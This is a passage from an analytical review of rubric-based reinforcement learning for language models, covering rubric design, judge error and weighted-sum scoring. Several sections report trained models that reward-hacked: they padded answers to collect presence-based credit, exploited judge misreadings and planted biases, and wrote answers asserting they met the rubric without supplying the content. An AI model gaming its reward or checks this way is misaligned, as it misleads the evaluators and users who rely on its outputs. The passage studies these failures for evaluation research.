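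Length alone does not explain the pattern. The science answers from the GPT-4o-mini run grew less than the medical answers from the GPT-OSS-120B run, yet their overall mark fell further. This is only weak evidence that the judge isn't merely penalising extra text, because there were only four runs and the two subjects may differ in how much detail a good answer needs.

### What the rubrics reward

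Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics ask for. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one checks, and then measured how much of the weight in each category the base and tuned models earned:

| What the criterion checks | Share of total weight | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
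| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is correct, as verified by the judge | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

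The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. Presence-based criteria make up so much of the score that the others can hardly affect it. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the overall 100-point score, while the decline on absence-based criteria subtracted less than 0.2. If the tuned model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost about 4 more points and still scored about 9 points above its base model.

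The rubrics have this imbalance because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than to list the ways it could go wrong. A doctor writing a rubric for a sprained ankle can list ice, a bandage and the signs that call for an X-ray, but has no reason to think of the false claim that movable toes rule out a fracture until it appears in an answer. The facts worth mentioning are limited in number, and any good reference answer contains many of them. There are endless false or irrelevant statements an answer could include, and a criterion that forbids one does not cover the others.

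Li and colleagues' method of generating rubrics probably adds to the imbalance. Their models start from a reference answer and later refine the rubric by comparing two high-quality answers. Both steps emphasize the merits of good answers, but a small model that has begun to pad its replies will make mistakes that none of those answers contained.

A simplified calculation shows how such a rubric leads to longer answers. Take one extra sentence in an answer. Let $p$ be the probability that it meets a presence-based criterion of weight $w$, and $q$ the probability that it breaks an absence-based criterion of weight $v$. If $W$ is the total weight of the rubric, the sentence changes the expected score by

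$$\Delta R = \frac{p\,w - q\,v}{W}$$

When a rubric has few absence-based criteria, $q$ is close to zero for most sentences, so nearly any sentence that might meet a criterion is worth adding. Even a false or irrelevant sentence doesn't lower the score if no criterion applies to it.

During training, the model doesn't see the rubric, so it has to write its answer without knowing which facts will count. Putting the rubric in the base model's instructions raised its reference-panel score on a set of medical prompts from 0.25 to 0.75. The tuned models never came near that score without the rubric. Covering more material is one way to meet criteria that the model can't see.

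For example, the tuned model earned more than twice as much of the rubric weight for safety disclaimers as the base model did, which accounts for about a fifth of its total gain. But the judges without a rubric rated it slightly lower than the base model for safety on the same kind of medical prompt. Advice to see a doctor satisfies the criterion even if it is a stock phrase at the end of the answer, and it does little for someone who has just read something false.

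### Evidence for and against this explanation

HealthBench partially tests whether the imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria causes the reversal, because its rubrics put more weight on what an answer should avoid. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and presence-based criteria 76.1%. The two evaluations disagree less on HealthBench, as they should if the imbalance is the cause. But HealthBench's prompts are also different, its criteria come from physicians, and the tuned model's answers grew by a factor of only 1.7. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap.

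The researchers also tested whether answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer. A plain comparison across prompts would be misleading, because some questions are harder than others or call for longer answers. They therefore took answers to 500 prompts from eight stages of training and measured each value against the average for its own prompt:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

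Here $x_{i,t}$ is the length or score of the answer to prompt $i$ at stage $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over all eight stages. After this adjustment, length had a correlation of 0.525 with the score on presence-based criteria and −0.005 with the score on absence-based criteria. The number of false claims also rose during training.

These correlations fit the explanation, but they would look much the same if it were wrong. Length and the presence-based score both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over the same eight stages will correlate. The absence-based score hardly moved, so it was unlikely to correlate with anything. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish a cause. Establishing one would require changing the rubrics, for instance by giving absence-based criteria more weight or adding criteria for specific faults, and training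 the model again.

The correctness row of the table on criteria fits the explanation poorly. The tuned model did slightly better than its base on the rubrics' few correctness criteria, scoring 39.1% against 36.2%. On HealthBench it scored 73.2% against 68.5%. The rubric-free judges, however, reported a decline in factual correctness on both sets of prompts. If rubrics missed the errors only because so few criteria mention correctness, the tuned model's scores on those criteria should have fallen.

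This may be because each criterion is marked only yes or no. One of the researchers' example correctness criteria requires that the answer contain "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions". An answer with one false claim fails it, and so does an answer with five. If the base model's answer already fails, the tuned model's answer can contain more errors without scoring lower on this criterion, whereas a mark from 1 to 7 can still go down. Other correctness criteria may cover a single point that the tuned model happened to get right. A rubric can therefore include a criterion for a fault and still not record that the fault has become worse.

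The researchers had the computing power for only one run per configuration, so they could not estimate how much their results depend on chance differences in training, though they did estimate how much they depend on the choice of test prompts. Because the four runs agree, the direction of the result is unlikely to be an accident. However, all four started from the same small model and took their rubrics from the same collection. The researchers also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but used them to study the training judge's errors.

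Results from Li and colleagues, who created the RubricHub collection, suggest that the reversal is not inevitable. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on answers that had scored well on their rubrics, then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on Arena-Hard-V2, a holistic evaluation, rose from 34.9 to 74.4.

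The difference may lie in the starting point. The model of Li and colleagues had been fine-tuned only briefly, on 30,000 examples, before reinforcement learning, so it probably had more to gain than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already write a decent short answer. The prompts in Arena-Hard-V2 are also general requests, where extra detail may do less harm than in medicine. A high score on this benchmark doesn't prove quality, since Liu and colleagues trained models that reached such scores by deceiving the judge.

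### The older argument from education

Teachers faced the same problem before anyone trained language models on rubrics. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argued that many pieces of student work would get one grade when marked by fixed criteria and another when marked as a whole, even if the markers made no mistakes. His argument concerned tasks without a single correct answer, such as essays, designs and performances.

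Sadler observed that experienced markers sometimes find a work mediocre overall even though it does well on each criterion. They also find some works brilliant that aren't outstanding on every criterion. Sadler didn't say which happens more often. Sometimes the markers can't explain the difference. In other cases they know that something crucial to the quality of the work isn't on the list of criteria, but the rules forbid them to consider it because the list amounts to a promise to students that nothing else will count.

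Sadler's explanation is that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for marking essays usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists, and even that collection was incomplete. If a marker applies the same short list to every essay, some essays will have important features that the list doesn't cover.

Sadler argues that a longer list of criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the value of one quality can depend on another. Six criteria already form 15 pairs, and a marker who scores each criterion separately ignores how they combine. In the medical answers, for example, a long list of possible causes is helpful if the causes are plausible and relevant to the patient, but harmful if several are wrong. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt, far more than the lists Sadler had in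 mind, and their rubric-free judges still reported losses that the rubric scores did not reflect.

Sadler also proposed a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. No one should be able to find or create an excellent work that falls short on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion and still not good. Reinforcement learning resembles a search for the second kind of work, because it produces many answers and reinforces those that score well. It does this with thousands of prompts, whereas a student might try to write for the rubric in a few assignments.

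The tuned medical model shows that the score can rise while a judge who looks at the whole answer thinks it has become worse. This is weaker than the counterexample this test requires, because the model's answers earned only 42.7% of the available weight and so were far from strong on every criterion, but it matters more for comparing two models.

Defenders of rubrics in education have questioned the evidence behind such arguments. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and that many considered only high-stakes marking. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* reports that they found little empirical support for any of the five main criticisms they reviewed, which include the limits of criteria and analytic assessment.

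The objection about evidence partly applies to Sadler's article, because he draws his observations from conversations with academics and gives no figures for how often the two ways of marking disagree. The experiment on medical answers does provide such figures, although its markers are language models. The objection about high-stakes marking matters less here, because a developer who compares a tuned model with its base wants to know which is better, and that is closer to awarding a grade than to helping a student improve.

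Sadler did not think holistic marking was reliable either. He noted that markers become more lenient or severe as they work through a pile, that an average essay can get a lower grade when it follows a run of good ones, and that what a marker knows about a student affects the grade. He expected separate judgements on criteria to have some of the same faults. He also accepted that the quality of an essay can't be established without someone's judgement. Medical answers differ because a doctor can check whether a particular claim is true.

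## Whether criteria kept out of training detect the loss

If rubrics missed the loss in the medical comparison only because the model had been trained on the same kind of rubric, criteria kept out of training should detect it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the best test of this prediction. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers afterwards.

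### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers scored the medical models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the example-specific criteria, which physicians wrote for each individual conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physician-consensus criteria, a fixed set of 34 on matters such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking for missing context. They measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, and about two of them apply to each conversation on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged every criterion separately, and both scores use HealthBench's formula, multiplied by 100.

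For the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness in its three seeds ended at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1, so even the best one lost more than 25 points. For the 8B model, coverage rose from 31.4 to 36.4 and appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

The loss appears with every judge, but its size varies. With Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, appropriateness fell 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna scored the base model at 33.7 and the tuned model at 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. On 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion, its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

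The prediction holds for appropriateness, but not for the reason given. The training reward used RubricHub's own criteria and neither set of HealthBench criteria. The researchers treat coverage as the score that training optimises because its criteria are of the same kind as RubricHub's, and coverage rose even though the model had never trained on its criteria. Keeping criteria out of training was therefore not enough to make them detect the loss, and the two sets gave different results because they check different things.

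The consensus criteria would also have detected the loss early. The researchers retrained the 4B models and scored them every 50 steps on 300 prompts. Appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first checkpoint, and it ended at 23.8.

### A baby with a fever

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The tuned model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words. Two consensus criteria apply, each worth 5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both unmet.

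One criterion says the answer should recommend care urgently enough, but without alarming the parent, and that the emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The other requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to give conditional advice for the likely situations. Listing more causes of fever earns no points on either criterion.

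In another of the paper's examples, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. That satisfies a criterion that checks only whether the advice is present, but the consensus criterion also covers how easily a worried parent would find it.

A very long reply can still meet both criteria. A second model, trained on the same rubrics but with the criteria grouped instead of added up individually, met both with a 5,277-character reply to the parent's five words. Because the comparison is between two trained models, the case illustrates what the criteria check, not how far the tuned model fell from its base.

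### Separate criteria and blind preference in four domains

The consensus criteria exist only for medicine, so the researchers wrote four general criteria for a wider comparison and fixed the evaluation before training had finished. An answer should deal with the main request before supplementary material, adapt to the context the user gave, include only helpful material without repetition (the "redundancy" criterion), and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged each criterion separately on 200 prompts per domain, and the score is the average pass rate.

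The judges also made blind pairwise comparisons of the same models, with 100 prompts for each of the three seeds. The table gives the number of pairs in which each judge preferred the base model, found no stable winner, or preferred the tuned model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: base / none / tuned | GPT-5.6-luna: base / none / tuned | Base's score on four criteria | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
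| Medicine | 136 / 93 / 71 | 229 / 55 / 16 | 50.0 | −28.9 |
| Science | 3 / 35 / 262 | 151 / 134 / 15 | 52.2 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 45 / 117 / 138 | 81 / 114 / 99 | 45.6 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0 / 8 / 292 | 4 / 30 / 266 | 38.9 | +16.0 |

In medicine, both kinds of evaluation show a loss. Scores fall by 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria and by almost the same amount on the general criteria, so a rubric-free judge would have been enough to detect it.

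Dialogue is the only domain in which the criteria show a loss and both rubric-free judges prefer the tuned model. This is the paper's best evidence that rubrics detect what overall judgement misses, but it isn't very strong, because the loss is the smallest of the three, ranging from 4.1 to 9.8 points across seeds, and GPT-5.6-luna's preference is close to even.

In science, the outcome depends on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna picks the base model by ten to one among the pairs with a winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never picks it. The reliability of these verdicts is a separate problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the more useful judge for comparing the two methods because it also scored the four criteria, so its holistic verdicts and criterion scores differ only in the question it was given.

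The criteria do not simply fail every long answer from a tuned model, since on writing they show an improvement, as do both judges' scores. The redundancy criterion was not lenient in this domain, since its pass rate fell by 37.5 points, more than in any other domain, when the researchers added unrequested material to the base model's answers. The researchers leave open why training improved the writing model.

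### Why a separate question exposes redundancy

On the 300 science pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the tuned model 262 times, but at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed the redundancy criterion, compared with 35 to 42% for the base model. Over all these prompts, the pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points for redundancy and by 14 to 18 for adapting to the user's context, while it rose by 1 for dealing with the main request. The average of the four criteria fell by 12 to 13 points, which implies that the pass rate for the remaining criterion, on uncertainty, hardly changed. Redundancy accounts for roughly 70% of that drop in the average.

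The tuned model's science answers were also more complete. The model's score rose from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with its own rubrics.

An overall judge has to combine such differences into one decision. Suppose the tuned answer is better on completeness by $a$ and worse on redundancy by $b$, and the judge gives these qualities the weights $v_c$ and $v_r$. Other things being equal, it prefers the tuned answer whenever

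$$v_c\,a > v_r\,b$$

The verdict then does not reflect $b$. A judge that decides only whether an answer includes unhelpful or repeated material does not weigh completeness against that material. The average of the four criteria also shows the loss, because none of them gives credit for completeness.

Separate questions may also prevent the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality influences its rating of another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of this effect in human raters, and of related effects in language models, as a reason for presenting criteria to a judge one at a time, as the study does. That evidence does not measure how much the design helps.

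None of this requires a prompt-specific rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges scored conciseness separately from completeness, and conciseness showed the largest drop of all. An evaluator who asks a holistic judge for several scores as well as a winner gets much of the same information.

### An error or a fair weighing

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a mistake in the science comparison depends on how much weight completeness should get, which nobody had specified. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) studies this situation. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option in at most 12 words. The fuller answer meets the first two of four criteria, and the shorter answer meets the other two. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the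 fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

Pan and colleagues hold that a list of criteria supports a verdict only if every permitted weighting gives the same winner. With $x_k$ as the difference between the answers on criterion $k$ and $W$ as the set of permitted weightings, the list supports the first answer only if

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

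and the second only if the corresponding maximum is below zero. For the two replies about the campus, the sum runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the criteria don't determine a winner. By this standard, a judge who prefers the more complete science answer has added a premise of its own, and so has one who prefers the shorter answer. An average of four criteria that leaves out completeness also makes a choice, because it gives completeness a weight of zero.

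The instructions for the judges in the science comparison listed four considerations in order: whether the answer deals with the question, fits the person asking, is accurate, and avoids unnecessary length. (A shorter description elsewhere in the paper omits accuracy.) Because length comes last, a judge could let completeness outweigh padding and still follow the list, if completeness counts as dealing with the question. But fit to the person comes second, and the tuned model had become worse at adapting to the user's context, so the order alone doesn't justify preferring it.

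Whether wider coverage justifies repetition also depends on the purpose of the answer. Someone who wants an overview of research methods may accept the repetition, and the researchers describe breadth as the goal on ResearchQA. But a parent asking about a baby's fever gains little from a twentieth possible cause. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preferences seem to reflect a similar distinction, since it preferred the tuned model in science and the base model in medicine.

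The pass rates can't show whether the trade was a good one, because an answer fails the redundancy criterion whether it has one superfluous sentence or is half padding. A fall from about 40% to almost zero means that nearly every answer now contains something unhelpful, but it doesn't measure how much. To call the judge wrong, I would need to know that amount, or what people who had to use the answers thought of them.

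A model can be criticised for not saying that it traded one criterion against another. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 pairs with a verified conflict between criteria and no rule for resolving it. In 29.8% of them, the model picked a winner without stating the premise it had relied on. An evaluator who sees only the winner cannot tell that a quality got worse.

### Outside rubrics that give a partial warning

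Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated their two medical runs on HealthBench, whose criteria they had not used in training. Every 50 steps, the model answered the same 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini (weaker judge) | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B (stronger judge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 100 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
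| 300 | 0.2820 | 0.3173 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

Under the weaker judge, the score on the outside rubric peaked at step 200 and then fell from 0.2925 to 0.2773. The paper reports this drop as 25% of the earlier gain, but the figures in its table give about 19%. The training judge's own score was still rising, so the reward gave no warning of the decline. An evaluator could have used the outside rubric to stop the run at step 200.

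The warning applies only to the later part of training. At step 450 the model still scored well above its base, so a comparison of only those two versions would have shown an improvement. In contrast, rubric-free marks on medical prompts fell overall by more than two points out of seven.

The run with the stronger judge is more troubling for supporters of outside rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose almost without interruption and stayed near its peak, which would have given an evaluator no reason for suspicion. Yet this is the run in which the rubric-free panel preferred the base model on most medical prompts.

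*Rubric Dropout* reports a clearer decline in a similar experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers with the rubrics of two outside benchmarks. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, the score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. On ResearchQA, it fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Answers this empty no longer contain the facts a rubric requires, so scores fall even on criteria that only test whether those facts are present. Such criteria are much less useful for detecting a loss of quality when a model keeps the facts but surrounds them with padding and errors.

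### How much an outside rubric pays for length

Longer answers can score higher on an outside rubric even without any training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median answer grew from about 500 characters in the concise version to about 1,900 in the detailed version for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' rubric scores rose with length.

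*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) presents evidence that rubric judges don't reward length as such. Longer answers to the same question scored higher in that study too, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But a group of answer sheets with about 520 characters per answer averaged 0.868, and a group with about 230 averaged 0.875. The researchers conclude that judges give credit for the criteria an answer covers, and that a longer answer to a given question scores higher only because it usually covers more of them. These answers were very short, so the result may not extend to replies of several pages. If it does, the problem is more that most rubric criteria don't take padding into account than that rubrics reward it.

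One remedy is to give length an explicit price. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a correction introduced with HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark based on clinicians' own chats:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score and $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters. With scores out of 100, $c$ is 2.94 points per thousand characters on HealthBench Professional and 7.84 on HealthBench Hard. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored almost the same on HealthBench Hard before the correction, at 38.3 and 38.6, but 32.0 and 41.2 after it.

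The choice of length penalty can determine whether a tuned model counts as better than its base. In the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the full HealthBench evaluation gave 21.2 for the base model and 30.8 for the tuned model, with average lengths of 2,067 and 3,444 characters. The lower penalty reduces these scores to 21.0 and 26.6, still a clear gain. The higher penalty reduces them to 20.7 and 19.5, a small loss. Neither penalty was meant for the full benchmark, so the calculation is only an illustration, but the two results disagree in the same way the judges did in science. Publishing the penalty lets readers see how the evaluator weighed length against score, although it doesn't help find false statements.

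### Criteria that name the failure

Held-out criteria help detect a loss of quality when they test for the failure that training produced. HealthBench has some criteria like this. About 15% of its weight goes to constraints, such as a penalty for listing a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones. In the strong-judge run, compliance with these constraints fell from 73.9% to 69.4%, but the overall score rose, so the total did not show this loss.

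Scores on these criteria also tend to fall when answers contain more errors. Across training checkpoints on HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that respected more constraints tended to contain fewer false claims (a correlation of −0.086), while answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more (+0.071). Both correlations are very weak, so a constraint score cannot replace checking the claims.

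A broadly worded criterion may catch less than its wording suggests. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote one that requires an answer to deal with the request, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They then altered the base model's answers in known ways and recorded how often the training judge marked the criterion unmet:

| Version of the base model's answer | Criterion unmet |
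|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Reworded, same content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The judge's verdicts changed a lot when material was added but barely changed when the most important sentence was missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the unmet verdicts on answers that differed only in added detail and considered 67.3% of them unwarranted. This criterion would have been useful for detecting a model that pads its answers, but nearly useless for detecting one that leaves out the advice to see a doctor.

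The four general criteria have a similar gap. One of them requires an answer to separate supported claims from uncertain ones, but none requires the claims to be true. A tuned model that wrote short, focused answers could score higher on all four even if those answers contained more errors.

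## Whether judge error or the adding up of criteria hides the loss

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, but it could also happen with a rubric that has no gaps. The judge may misread the criteria and give credit for things the answer doesn't contain, or the weighted sum may let many small gains outweigh one serious failure. A better judge would solve the first problem and a different formula would solve the second, but neither would supply a missing criterion.

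### How often the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error on the criteria that a model had only just started to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the reference panel applied the rubrics. Let $A_t$ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, for which the training judge gives credit at checkpoint $t$ but gave none at the checkpoint before. Let $U_t$ be the part of that set that all three panel judges find unmet. With $w_c$ as the weight of criterion $c$, the exploitation rate is

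$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{c \in U_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

If the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 3 out of 10 points, or 30%. A credit counts toward the numerator only if every panel judge rejects it, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

| Prompts | Weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong training judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
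|---|---|---|
| Medical | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at exploiting the judge, because the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once real progress stops. Real progress did stop in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score for the model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450. But random mistakes would come and go from one checkpoint to the next. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so undeserved credits must have been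 accumulating.

The panel can be wrong too. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge agrees with experts about as well as the panel does, so some of the credits that it gave in training and that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

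### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 of these undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations of the training judge and the panel and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three items, each with an explanation, and the answer only names several items |
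| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the recommendation |
| Accepting an imprecise match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a specific claim, and the answer discusses the topic without making the claim |

The instructions told the judges to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, but the most common specific error, at 32.9%, was to pass an answer that met only one of two required conditions. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that such errors come with rubric checking in general. However, a language model sorted the errors into types, which may have made them look more uniform than they were.

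All three kinds of error give credit for content that an answer lacks, which was not the problem with the long answer about the sprained ankle.

### Judges with a planted bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that a biased judge can cause a loss while the rubric stays the same. Its training environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One applies the rubric as usual, and the other only checks whether the answer has a certain feature. The reward is

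$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the researchers know the bias, they can track the ordinary rubric score separately from the bonus.

They tested four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B once on HealthBench and once on VerInstruct, a set of prompts that test instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score fell or levelled off.

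The models began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On HealthBench, they started around step 68 for blessings and around step 460 for self-praise. Early in training, answers with a blessing were about as likely to be good as other answers, while answers with self-praise were more often poor. When a feature appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them. By this logic, a bias towards long answers should be among the first that a model exploits, but CHERRL did not include one.

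A planted bias toward self-praise did the most damage. After the VerInstruct run with this bias, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 31.7 for the base model and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the same model scored 10.5 and its base 10.3. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares the planted preference. The damage may also have been smaller on Arena-Hard's prompts, which differ from those in IFBench. After the HealthBench run with self-praise, both kinds of evaluation showed a loss.

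CHERRL shows that judge error alone can cause a loss of quality. Its planted bonus of 0.5 is large and easy to earn, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from judge error in ordinary training.

### Answers that only claim to be correct

In *OPD Before RL*, a study from October 2026, a similar failure arose without a planted bias. A stronger model that could see the rubrics wrote sample answers to science prompts from RubricHub. A smaller model learned to imitate them and then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers as containing mentions of the rubric or claims about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. When one prompt asked for the derivation of a physics formula, the model wrote that its answer contained a full derivation and met the rubric's criteria, and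 the judge gave it a perfect score. Another model's answer, which supplied actual formulas, got 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, but told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The model's average score over all its answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model had been prepared differently, by learning from the stronger model's word-by-word probabilities instead of imitating complete answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the first model picked up the habit from the sample answers, because they had told the stronger model to maximise its rubric score.

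Judge error alone hid the loss in this case. The rubrics already required the missing content, and changing the grading instructions was enough to expose its absence. A similar warning did not improve the overall judge that Liu and colleagues' models had misled. However, the regrading covered only the flagged answers, and a phrase search would probably miss other tricks. In another run by the same researchers, the model earned undeserved credit by writing outlines of answers.

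### Where two judges disagree

An evaluator who has no panel can at least check whether a second judge reaches the same conclusion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents open-source software for rubric-based evaluation, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Both applied the same 931 criteria to the work of three AI research assistants. The judges ranked the assistants in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet as the judge.

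The judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword into overlapping categories, so the figures for each category are approximate. If the pattern holds, a second judge is most likely to change the result on criteria that require assessing what the answer says. Agreement between judges does not prove accuracy, because both can make the same mistake.

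In Rao and Callison-Burch's other test, which used 100 synthetic conversations with reference labels, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. With such a judge, a criterion against padding would do little to expose the main fault of the tuned medical model. They had only one criterion on length and warn against drawing general conclusions from it. Other judges may not share this weakness, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed nearly every tuned science answer on redundancy.

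### What a better judge leaves unexplained

If judge error were the whole cause, an accurate judge should remove the loss. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong training judge reduced the loss considerably but didn't remove it.

The full panel's evaluation is stronger evidence, because the panel applied the rubrics itself and still preferred the tuned medical model. Credits that the training judge gave but the panel rejected can't have contributed to that result. The same three judges preferred the base model when they had no rubric, so they could recognise faults in the tuned answers, but the rubric scores did not reflect those faults even when the rubrics were applied correctly.

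Judge error could still hide the loss if the panel shares some errors with the training judge, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Those errors would favour a model that had learned to exploit them. The comparison with human experts doesn't rule this out, because it used answers by GPT-4 models that had not been trained against these rubrics.

### The case against the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces the loss to the formula. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum, and leaving aside clipping, raising $p_i$ for a desirable criterion changes the expected reward at a constant rate:

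$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

If a rubric gives two criteria the same weight, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care. The reminder is much easier to learn, so a model can lose the points for the decision and make them up with easy additions. The paper calls this compensation.

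The proposed remedy is to group the criteria that belong together and give credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of them. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, by including something desirable or avoiding something undesirable. Let $v_G$ be the verdict on a group $G$, $W_G$ the group's weight, and $W$ the total weight of all groups. Then

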